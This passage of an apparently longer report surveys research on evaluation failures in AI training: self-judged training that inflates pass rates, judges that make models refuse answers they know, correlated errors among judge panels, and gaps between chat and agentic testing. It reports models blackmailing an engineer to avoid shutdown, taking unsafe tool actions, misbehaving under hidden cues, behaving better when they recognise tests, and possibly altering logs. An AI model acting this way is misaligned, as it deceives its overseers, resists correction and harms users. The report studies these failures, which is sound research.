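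For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the score was close to zero even when the teacher both wrote and judged the answers (−0.1 percent for the Mistral students and 1.7 percent for the Qwen students). This may mean that neither judge favored its own student. But the score only measures how differently the two judges treat the students, so it would also be near zero if both judges overrated the same style. A high score shows that the judges disagree, but not which of them is closer to the truth.

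### Training a model on its own verdicts

Zhou tested the closest possible connection, in which one model writes the answers, supplies the reward and grades the result. In each round of training, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school math questions. It then judged each answer without seeing the correct answer. DPO training made the answers it accepted more likely and the ones it rejected less likely.

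On 1,319 new questions, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent. Accuracy, measured against correct answers that neither the model nor the judge saw, stayed near 20 percent. A developer who had only the judge's verdicts would have concluded that the model was almost always right.

Zhou repeated the training with a reward for matching the known answer. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy hardly changed, and accuracy rose by about 3 points. The inflation therefore came from the judge's reward, not from the training method.

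The new mistakes also misled judges that had taken no part in training. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted in one of three training runs:

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Unanimous panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma | 44% | 55% |

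The panel accepted an answer only if all three members did, the strictest way to combine their votes. It still accepted 55 percent of the wrong answers in the best of the three runs, and 65 percent on average.

If the three judges had made mistakes independently, the panel's error rate would have been the product of their individual rates, about 24 percent before training and 47 percent after. The actual rate was higher both times. After training, most of the panel's failure came from the high error rate of each judge, and the overlap between their mistakes added only about 8 points. The judges all got worse because training against one of them led the model to wrong answers that the others also accepted.

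Using the panel as the reward did not help. The panel's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41 to 73 percent on average, and that of a Qwen3-14B judge outside the panel rose from 56 to 85 percent.

#### How far the score can drift from the truth

A short calculation shows when this kind of inflation can be large. Let $A$ be the model's accuracy, $F$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $M$ the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge's pass rate is $A(1-M) + (1-A)F$, so it exceeds the true accuracy by

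$$(1-A)F - AM \;\le\; 1-A$$

The gap cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong. With an accuracy of 0.2, the gap can reach 0.8, and Zhou measured 0.735.

Zhou deliberately kept the accuracy low by switching off the model's reasoning and making it reply in a fixed format. When the same model could reason before answering, it started at 84 percent accuracy on a related set of questions, and the gap after training was only 0.086. On a set of factual questions where it was already 89 percent accurate, there was no inflation. The effect was also less consistent in another model, Gemma-3-12B, where it appeared in three of five runs.

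These conditions limit how far the headline figures apply to current products. The 94 percent pass rate comes from a small model that could not use most of its ability. The calculation still applies to a stronger model on problems it usually gets wrong, which are the ones where a developer is most likely to lack an answer key.

#### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to recompute the answer and to reject it when uncertain helped little. On a set of 128 questions, the judge still accepted 71.9 percent of the trained model's wrong answers. When Zhou made it write down its own answer before comparing, that rate fell to 1.2 percent. The judge could see the model's answer in both cases, so the difference came from whether it had first written down its own answer.

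If a judge works out its own answer independently and accepts only exact matches, it can accept a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake. Its false acceptance rate therefore cannot exceed its own error rate on those questions, which was about 7 percent here. The actual rate was 71.9 percent, far above this limit, so the judge cannot have been working independently, whatever its instructions were.

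The remedy had favorable conditions because the judge had a large advantage over the model it was judging. The same network solved 93 percent of the problems as a judge but only about 20 percent in the restricted format used for training. A programming experiment by Zhou shows that the remedy can fail without such an advantage. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each problem and used a judge to pick one. For a judge with 8 billion parameters, answering first reduced the gap between its approval and the true success rate from 0.378 to 0.227. For a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.588 to 0.637.

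Answering first therefore keeps a judge from being misled by the response it is grading, but does not prevent mistakes it would have made anyway. The method also requires answers that can be compared with each other, so it does not suit tasks such as advising a grieving person.

### When a judge rejects correct answers of one kind

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied judges that reject too much, whereas Zhou's judge accepted too much. They did 814 training runs with two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which answered short factual questions or said "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering was worthwhile only if the judge was more than 50% likely to accept the answer.

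At its ordinary setting, the main judge, Qwen3.5-9B, accepted so many wrong answers that the models never learned to say "I don't know". Yue and Vance therefore made it stricter, until it accepted only 35 percent of the untrained model's answers. For the Llama model, this meant rejecting any answer that the judge gave less than about a 98 percent chance of being correct. The judge rejected "Rome", the correct answer for the capital of the Roman Republic, because it gave that answer a 96 percent chance.

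The 750 training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states. Llama answered 12 of these correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of the 12. Before training, Llama could also name the capitals of 187 former states that were not in the training questions. After training, it answered "I don't know" for 98 percent of these states, including the Ottoman Empire and Yugoslavia, but for only 1 percent of the present-day states whose capitals it had known.

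The model had retained the answers. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it named the right capital for 94 percent of the former states it had refused to answer about.

#### How a few verdicts became a rule

To check that the 12 verdicts were responsible, Yue and Vance took the rejections of another judge, based on Mistral, and used them as a fixed answer key. They then changed only the verdicts on the 12 correct answers about former states. The table shows how many of the other former-state capitals each model then refused to give, out of those it had known:

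| Correct training answers rejected, out of 12 | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Each figure is the average of only two runs, but the pattern is clear in both models. In a version with a more lenient key, rejecting all 12 answers instead of none raised Llama's refusals from 5 to 90 percent.

The trained models were also more extreme than their judges. Across four strict judges, Llama refused to give 62 to 95 percent of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted. A judge that was only less confident about one kind of question produced a model that nearly stopped answering questions of that kind.

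Mistakes about single answers, by contrast, mostly did not carry over to new questions. On training questions, a judge rewarded its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points. The student had memorized those answers one by one, and there was no pattern to apply elsewhere. A judge's overall error rate is a poor guide to the harm it can do in training, because a few errors about one recognizable kind of question can matter more than many scattered ones.

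#### Why ordinary tests missed the loss

Yue and Vance compared these models with others that were trained with random rejections and gave the response "I don't know" equally often. Out of every 100 new questions, the judges' models refused to answer 25.5 that they had been able to answer before, and the comparison models refused 26.6. The totals were nearly the same, although the judges' models' refusals were concentrated in a few kinds of question.

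Strictness lowered Llama's score against the true answers on the main set of questions from 80.7 to 69.0 out of 100. A developer who saw this drop would probably choose a milder setting. When the judge was set to accept as many answers as the answer key did, Llama scored 81 to 82 with two of the judges, about the same as with their ordinary settings, and gave fewer wrong answers. But it refused to give 42 percent of the known former-state capitals with one of these judges and 38 percent with the other.

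Testing with the training judge would make the problem worse, because the refusals would raise the test score. Under the same scoring rule, a correct capital that the judge rejects earns 0, while "I don't know" earns 0.5.

A panel did not solve the problem either. Yue and Vance combined five judges by majority vote and set the panel to be as strict as a single judge. The panel distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than its members did, but it still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 correct answers about former states. The Qwen model then refused to give 85 percent of the former-state capitals it had previously given correctly, and the Llama model 95 percent. The judges came from different laboratories but rejected many of the same correct answers. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three others also rejected it 76 to 88 percent of the time.

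The strict setting was part of the problem. A looser panel would have rejected only two to four of the 12 answers, but Yue and Vance did not train a model with it. The much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, at its ordinary setting, caused no loss of capitals. Yue and Vance recommend counting the judge's rejections by kind of question before training, and counting the model's refusals the same way afterward.

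They assembled the list of former states after noticing that judges rejected such answers, so the size of the effect is not typical of all questions. They also found a similar loss on questions that asked which country a place is in. Models trained with the judges' rejections refused to answer 83 percent of the questions of this type that Llama had answered correctly and consistently, compared with 42 percent for models trained with equally strict random rejections. It is unknown whether the same thing happens in long, open-ended answers. In one attempt with a different task, the judges' rejections did not cluster by kind, so there was no pattern to test.

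### Preferences that pass through scores alone

In all these experiments, a person who read the relevant answers closely enough could have noticed the problem. Kim and Choi (2026) asked in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* whether a judge can pass on a preference through text that shows no sign of it. They gave a judge a favorite animal, either with an instruction such as "You love elephants" or through extra training. A student model then wrote lists of numbers or invented syllables, and its reward was based on the probability the judge assigned to each list. The student never saw the judge's instruction or any text from the judge.

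Kim and Choi paired each run with another that started from the same model but had a judge with a different favorite animal. In 17 of the 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals, the student's own preference moved toward its judge's animal by more than chance would explain. The effect disappeared when they removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges differed.

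The relative probability of the two animals' names typically differed by about 7 percent between the paired runs, which is too little to notice in conversation. The students had only 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and the reward was the probability of a text, whereas most judges assess its quality. Kim and Choi report that judges that favor rude, harsh or persuasive answers could pass on those traits as well.

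They detected no transfer when the judge and the student came from different model families. This is a reason to use an unrelated judge in training, though the measurement could have missed a small effect. The result also means that reading the training data is not a complete check on what a judge has passed on to the student.

### How many independent judges a panel is worth

Panels failed in Zhou's experiments and in Yue and Vance's because their members made similar mistakes. Afrin and Shihab give a formula for how much such overlap reduces the value of a panel. Suppose that $J$ judges score an answer, that each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and that the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\rho$. The variance of their average error is

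$$\frac{1}{J^2}\Big[J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2\Big] = \frac{\sigma^2}{J}\Big[1+(J-1)\rho\Big]$$

The first term in the brackets on the left comes from the judges' separate variances, and the second from the overlap between each pair. If the errors were independent, the second term would vanish and the variance would be $\sigma^2/J$. The panel is therefore as precise as a smaller number of independent judges:

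$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

Five judges with an error correlation of $\rho = 0.5$ are equivalent to $5/3$, or about 1.7, independent judges. A hundred such judges are equivalent to 1.98. The number never exceeds $1/\rho$, which is 2 here, however many judges the developer adds.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured shared errors in a panel of nine language models that sorted items into categories with known correct labels. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1 percent), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. On about half of those 51 items, the judges saw a contradiction where there was none.

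Panels are still useful. When Afrin and Shihab used judges to choose the best of 32 answers to math questions, a panel of five overstated the quality of the chosen answer much less than single judges did and chose correct answers slightly more often. More elaborate ways of combining the five scores were no better than a plain average at finding correct answers. However, the model that wrote the answers was very weak, solving only 3 percent of the problems.

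#### Measured overlap between models' mistakes

Correlated errors are common well beyond these panels. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and asked how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer:

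| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models made more similar mistakes when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and designs differed. Some of this overlap may come from misleading questions or errors in the answer key, which would affect good models alike. But Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when models rated how well résumés fit job descriptions.

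Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. This is close to Zhou's remedy, because the judge answers each question before grading. The judges still overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they had given the same one. They also underrated models more accurate than themselves. Suppose a judge is wrong on 40 percent of the questions that a model gets wrong, and that when both are wrong, their answers match 60 percent of the time. The judge will then accept 24 percent of the model's mistakes.

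Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two good models will agree often just because both are right. The measure therefore compares the observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ with the agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ expected from two independent models of the same accuracy:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

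A value of 0 means no more agreement than independent models would show, and 1 means complete agreement. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers to difficult questions as right or wrong without an answer key. Models more similar to a judge tended to get higher marks from it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of those higher marks were deserved, since a model similar to a good judge tends to be good itself. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

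In one case, a large Qwen judge marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, at 51 percent to 41 percent. Like Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may have changed. If the trend has continued, replacing a weak judge with a strong one from another company reduces the number of errors but leaves a larger share of them in common.

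### Why disagreement cannot reveal an error that all judges share

A developer might hope to find a panel's mistakes by looking for answers on which the judges disagree. To see what this can find, write judge $j$'s score for an answer as

$$r_j = q + c + u_j$$

where $q$ is the answer's true quality, $c$ is the error that all the judges share, and $u_j$ is the error specific to judge $j$. The average score is $\bar r = q + c + \bar u$, so a judge differs from the average by

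$$r_j - \bar r = u_j - \bar u$$

The shared error has dropped out, along with the true quality. Disagreement depends only on the errors specific to each judge. If the errors are independent of one another, the expected disagreement (the average squared distance from the mean score) and the variance of the panel's error are

$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\text{panel error}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}$$

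Suppose two panels each have five judges, and every judge has an error variance of 1. The judges share nine tenths of that variance in the first panel and none of it in the second.

| Panel | Expected disagreement | Variance of the panel's error |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared errors | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Separate errors | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The judges in the first panel agree with each other much more closely, but their average is much less accurate. A developer who took agreement as a sign of reliability would choose that panel by mistake.

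Other statistics cannot do better. Afrin and Shihab's proof, mentioned earlier, works by changing the true quality and the shared error by opposite amounts. For any function $h$ of the answer that averages zero over the possible answers, let

$$q' = q + h, \qquad c' = c - h$$

Then $q' + c' + u_j = q + c + u_j$, so every judge gives every answer the same score as before. For example, suppose three judges score answer A at 8, 7 and 8, and answer B at 6, 5 and 6. A may be two points better, or the two may be equally good, with all three judges overrating A by one point and underrating B by one point. The scores are the same in both cases, so anything a developer could calculate from them is also the same, including the average, the level of disagreement and the result of any vote.

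Zhou's known answers provided an outside check that could distinguish such cases, as did the answer keys used to measure correlations between models' errors.

Where no answer key exists, researchers often treat a stronger judge's scores as the truth and subtract them from the panel's scores. If the stronger judge makes random errors, the subtraction adds the same errors to every panel member's result, so the panel members can appear to share errors that they don't. If the stronger judge has the same bias as the panel, the subtraction cancels the bias, and the panel looks better than it is. Using two outside checks can remove the falsely shared errors, but only if the checks' errors are unrelated to each other and to the panel's.

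## Training and test prompts drawn from the same situations

A test measures how often a model fails on the test's prompts. If people use the model for other things, it may fail far more often than it did in the test, even if every verdict in the test was correct.

### A failure rate belongs to a mix of prompts

Suppose a model fails on 1 percent of chat prompts and 30 percent of agentic tasks. Its developer tests it on 1,000 cases, 950 of them chat and 50 agentic. The expected result is 9.5 chat failures and 15 agentic failures, for an overall failure rate of about 2.5 percent. If the model's actual work is half chat and half agentic, it will fail 15.5 percent of the time, more than six times as often as in the test.

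Let $t$ be the share of agentic tasks in the test, $u$ their share in use, and $f_a$ and $f_c$ the failure rates in agentic tasks and in chat. Then

$$\text{rate in use} - \text{rate in test} = (u - t)(f_a - f_c) = 0.45 \times 0.29 \approx 0.13$$

The gap disappears if the test has the same mix as actual use, or if the model is equally reliable in both situations. Using the same prompt distribution for training and testing tends to make both factors large. If that distribution is mostly chat, the model gets little practice at agentic tasks, which keeps $f_a$ high, and the test includes few of them, which keeps $t$ low.

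A bigger test with the same mix doesn't solve the problem. With 10,000 cases, the result would usually fall between 2.1 and 2.8 percent, but this more precise estimate would still apply only to the test's mix. Reporting the two situations separately helps, because 15 failures in 50 agentic tasks would be alarming, and the developer could then work out the failure rate for any mix. But if the test has no agentic tasks, the measured failure rate will be 1 percent whether the model would fail none of them or all of them.

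The flaw in this example is an error of learning in a situation that the test rarely samples. The standard can be right, and so can the scorer's verdicts on all 1,000 cases, whereas raters who enjoy flattery misjudge answers they have read. Hiring new raters or changing the judge model would leave the result at 2.5 percent, but the original raters would find the flaw if they judged more agentic tasks. Raters who share a standard with training are good at catching errors of learning, as the earlier worked example showed, but only in the situations they judge.

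### Older datasets with the same authors in both halves

This problem predates ChatGPT. Researchers paid crowdworkers to write questions, then split the questions at random into training and test sets, so the same people wrote both. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examined three such datasets. In one, OpenBookQA, 84 people wrote 5,457 questions, and one person wrote about a quarter of them.

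Geva and her coauthors held out all the questions by five of the writers, trained a model on the rest, and compared its accuracy on the held-out questions with the accuracy on a random split of the same size. They did this for five groups of writers. On OpenBookQA, accuracy on the held-out writers' questions was 12 to 23 points lower every time. On the other two datasets, it fell in only about half the cases.

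Geva and colleagues tested whether the new writers' questions were harder. They took the most productive writers one at a time and moved some of each writer's questions into the training set. In two of the three datasets, accuracy on that writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points, so the model had needed examples of that writer's style. The researchers recommended that different people write the training and test questions.

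Different people may still follow the same instructions. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) looked at the sample questions that researchers had shown to crowdworkers for 14 datasets. The most common wording in each set of samples appeared, on average, in 59 percent of the training questions and 62 percent of the test questions. The wording was much less common when Parmar's team collected questions for two of the datasets without showing samples.

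For DROP, a dataset of questions about numbers in a text, the usual wording was "How many" followed by something like "field goals" or "yards". A model trained only on questions with this wording scored 75.7 on similar test questions and 31.8 on the other test questions. A model trained on all the questions scored 76.0 and 78.9 on the same two groups. The other questions were therefore no harder, but the first model's training had not included them. Across seven datasets, a small model trained on all the questions still did about 7 percent better on those with the usual wording. The advantage was about 3 percent for a larger model, so the effect may be even weaker in today's models.

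Shared prompts can also make the test of a reward model look more informative than it is. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) asked whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of a chat model trained against it. They built ten reward models with different amounts of mislabeled data and used each in turn as a substitute for human preferences. When they measured accuracy and quality on the same prompts, the rank correlation was 0.61 for reinforcement learning. It fell steadily as they reworded or replaced more of the prompts used to measure accuracy. When they used the reward model only to pick the best of several answers, the correlation was 0.75 with shared prompts, and rewording had less effect.

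### Training on a leaderboard's own questions

Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by visitors' votes, gets new questions every day. A developer can train a model on the kind of question that visitors ask, even though it can't know the exact questions in advance. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) estimated how much this helps by training three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena.

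They then compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested each copy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the exam score fell slightly. This suggests that the model became better at Arena's questions but not better in general, although a multiple-choice exam is a poor measure of how well a model answers open questions. The Arena examples may also have taught it a style of answer that GPT-4o rates highly, and the experiment does not separate this effect from practice with the questions.

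Arena replied that ArenaHard is a static set scored by a judge model, not by human votes, so the result does not show that a developer could make the same gain in the live ranking. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its scores correlate at 98.6 percent with Arena's rankings. Arena's objection is fair, because that correlation might not hold for a model trained on Arena's own data. However, 7.3 percent of the live questions asked in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, so a model trained on one month's data has already seen some of the next month's test questions.

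Developers did not have equal opportunity to do this. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. Many of these researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and Arena disputes several of their other figures.

According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the company gives developers conversations from tests of their unreleased models to help them improve the models. It also marks a model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted after its release. New votes correct a score that was high by luck, but they come from the same kind of visitor asking the same kind of question as in the shared conversations.

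Training on these questions makes sense for an AI developer whose customers resemble Arena's visitors, but other AI developers need to know how unusual the mix of questions is. Singh and colleagues note that Arena limited prompt length and that many of its visitors were software developers. One published sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

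### Good behavior in chat and bad behavior with tools

The difference between chat and agentic tasks matters more for safety because a model with tools can do harm directly. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) gave five open models the same harmful requests in plain chat and with tools. The tools let a model take actions such as transferring money, retrieving a patient's records or changing a student's grade. The study used fixed rules to classify actions as unsafe, for example when the model had left out a required authorization, so a judge's taste could not affect the scoring of actions.

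| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe actions with tools | Unsafe actions on requests refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 29% | 23% |
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 54% | 52% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 35% | 29% |

A developer with only the chat results would have rated Llama and Qwen as equally safe, although Qwen took unsafe actions nearly twice as often. Command R's figures were low because it used a tool on only 11 percent of the harmful requests, but every one of those uses was unsafe.

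The prompts with tools also named the tools, so the wording changed along with the situation. A safety reminder in the system prompt reduced the problem but did not remove it. Gemma acted unsafely on 25 percent of the requests it had refused in chat when the system prompt was neutral, and on 3 percent when it included the reminder. Qwen's rate fell from 63 to 39 percent.

Refusals learned in chat can carry over to tool use. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) trained models to refuse in text, with no tool use in the training data, and in three cases the models also became more careful about using a tool. The method did not work cleanly on every model, and each result comes from a single training run. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) found that refusals did not always carry over when frontier models controlled a robot, though its samples were small.

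Chat tests can also miss a change for the worse. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained the open model gpt-oss-20b on different versions of a written constitution. None of the trained models showed severe misbehavior when asked broad questions in chat. In agentic scenarios, the models trained on two versions with rules not grounded in values took harmful actions in 9.6 and 6.5 percent of cases, compared with 2.4 percent for the original model. A model trained on a version with rules grounded in values took harmful actions in 3.7 percent of cases, which was not clearly worse than the original.

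#### Safety training that fixes only the tested situations

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar split in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and had begun to misbehave more widely. After safety training on chat-like prompts, the model behaved well in chat but continued to misbehave in agentic tasks. Testing it only in chat would have suggested that the problem was gone.

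Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, produced the same pattern on purpose. They first trained GPT-4o to write programs with hidden security holes, which also makes a model give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Then they trained it on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. Harmful answers to standard test questions, such as how to make a quick buck, almost disappeared. When the system prompt asked for answers written as Python code, as in the earlier training, the rate of harmful answers was still only 0.41 percent, but that was about ten times as high as without the prompt.

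Combining the insecure programs and the conversations in one round of training had a much larger effect. With 20 percent insecure programs, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of the standard questions, but to 22.3 percent when the system prompt asked for Python.

The cue can be something other than code. Dubiński and colleagues trained another copy of GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When a user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of the model's answers were harmful, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. A developer that took its test questions from the same ordinary conversations as its safety training would probably never include the cue.

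### Training close to the blackmail test

In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which a model faces a fictional dilemma. In one, a model learns from a company's emails that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude 4 models, sometimes tried to blackmail the engineer.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to Claude's safety training, nearly all of which had been chat without tools. In one experiment, the researchers added descriptions of tools and more varied system prompts to the chat exercises. The users' requests stayed the same and the model never needed the tools, but its behavior in the fictional dilemmas improved faster.

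Anthropic's first remedy was to train on dilemmas like those in the test. The researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of dilemmas, each giving the model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the model did not take the unethical option. In another version, they gave the model extra instructions that led it to explain its ethical reasons in the responses, then removed those instructions before training.

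They also tried material that was much less like the test, which they call "difficult advice". In these conversations, a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. The table shows how often the trained models misbehaved, averaged over three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime):

| Added training | Amount of text | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
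| Similar dilemmas, ordinary responses | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, responses with ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

A developer who had only these tests would judge the last two rows equally good. Kutasov and colleagues also used an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which checks for a wider range of bad behavior. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehavior on that assessment, but training on the advice did, with about one twenty-eighth as much text.

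The advice differed from the dilemmas in its responses as well as its distance from the test. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution. When the researchers skipped this step, the misbehavior rate was 19 percent, no better than with ordinary responses to dilemmas that resembled the test. The advice was also unlike the test in format, but the researchers had chosen its subject with the same failure in mind, since the process for writing the prompts began with a description of the behavior that worried Anthropic.

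#### What a perfect score shows afterward

A perfect score on the blackmail test means less if the developer has trained the model on similar dilemmas. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30 percent chance that a model has a broad tendency to do harm in pursuit of its goals, and that a model without this tendency always passes. Without such training, a model with the tendency might pass only 5 percent of the time, so a pass would lower the probability of the tendency from 30 to 2 percent. If training raises that pass rate to 95 percent without changing how the model behaves elsewhere, a pass would lower the probability only to 29 percent.

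The score would still show that the model had learned to behave well in those scenarios. That result was not guaranteed, since the first 30 million tokens reduced misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent. Kutasov and colleagues think it is sensible to train directly on a narrow problem, such as one way of getting around the model's safeguards. They object to doing so here because they regard blackmail as a symptom of a broader problem.

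Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic says it trained on these dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5 almost never used blackmail in the test, but in situations very different from those in its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the two Claude 4.6 models, which did not have this training. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

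Sonnet 4.5 may also have done well because it could tell it was being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reported that the model recognized many of Anthropic's alignment tests and appeared to behave better as a result. Practice with artificial dilemmas might teach a model to recognize them, but it is probably not the only cause of this recognition. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Opus 4.5 mentioned being in a test about as often as Sonnet 4.5 did, though it was trained differently.

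Practice on one kind of scenario is less help on a more varied test. *AM-Bench* (2026) measured this type of misbehavior under a wider set of conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.6's misbehavior rate was near zero in every condition, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's averaged 62.1 percent. Anthropic had not trained Sonnet 4.6 on its artificial dilemmas, so this result is better evidence of good behavior than Sonnet 4.5's score on the blackmail test. The test still covers only one family of failures, and Anthropic has since searched for other kinds of agentic failure.

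### Why OpenAI found a weaker effect

Anthropic also reduced blackmail by training on documents that did not resemble the test. Some discussed Claude's constitution, and others were stories about AI systems behaving well. Training on a large set of both lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reported a less encouraging result. Midtraining is an extra stage between pretraining and the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. OpenAI used a model about the size of its o4-mini and midtrained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose to behave well. A second copy was trained on documents about AI systems that choose to behave badly, and a third skipped midtraining. All three then had the same training in mathematics, programming and reasoning, with no safety training.

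The effect of the documents faded as the tests became less like them:

- On multiple-choice questions about the same kinds of scenario, the copy with good examples did best and the copy with bad examples did worst. The differences were smaller for questions based on a textbook, which were slightly further from the training documents.
- On five of seven sets of chat tests, the copies with good and bad examples did about equally well. Both did at least as well as the third copy on all seven.
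- On agentic tests, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly.

A developer that had used only the multiple-choice questions would have concluded that the documents worked. The chat results suggest that the AI systems' behavior in the documents mattered less than the documents' subject. OpenAI's researchers think that exposure to text about alignment in any form may have made alignment more salient to the model.

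*Model Spec Midtraining*, by Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), helps explain why the two companies' results differ. The researchers trained open models on documents discussing a written specification and then on short conversations demonstrating the behavior it describes. In agentic tests similar to Anthropic's, the misbehavior rate fell from 68 to 5 percent for one model and from 54 to 7 percent for another. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to these reductions.

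| | Anthropic's constitution documents | OpenAI's midtraining | *Model Spec Midtraining* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the documents contain | Discussion of Claude's values, and stories about well-behaved AI | Scenarios in which an AI chooses a good or bad action | Discussion of a specification and the reasons for it |
| Training that followed | General chat from Anthropic's usual training | Mathematics, programming and reasoning | Conversations that demonstrate the specified behavior |
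| Result in agentic tests | Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% | No significant difference on average | Misbehavior fell from 68% to 5% and from 54% to 7% |

OpenAI's models were not trained on demonstrations of good behavior after they were trained on the documents, so the findings of Li and colleagues suggest the documents would have a weak effect. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate that effect. Anthropic's models were trained on at least some general chat, which may have helped them apply what they learned from the documents.

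The content of the documents may matter too. Anthropic's documents explained reasons and described Claude itself, while OpenAI's described what fictional systems chose to do and why. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic also reduced misbehavior using only stories about fictional AI systems.

The later reinforcement learning also differed. Anthropic's exercises rewarded harmless behavior, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers and working programs. Anthropic found that the benefit of its documents lasted through this stage, but this doesn't show that the benefit would survive long training unrelated to safety.

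The companies' results conflict less on blackmail, which OpenAI tested as part of its chat group. On that test, the copy that had read good examples did better than the copy that had read bad ones, and both did substantially better than the copy that had read neither. The results conflict mostly on whether the benefit extends to other tests. None of the three studies put both companies' documents through the same later training, so they cannot show which of these differences matters most.

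## Developers' expectations about what can go wrong

Developers train against and test for the failures they expect, so they can miss a failure in both training and testing if nobody on the team has imagined it. They can still miss it after replacing the raters, rubric, judge model and prompts, because the new raters will look for the same problems as the old ones and the new prompts will describe the same kinds of situation.

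### From a list of risks to a test result

A team building an agent that writes and runs code might worry that the agent will delete files without permission, but not consider that it could alter the logs that record its actions.

| Step | Deleting files | Altering logs |
|---|---|---|
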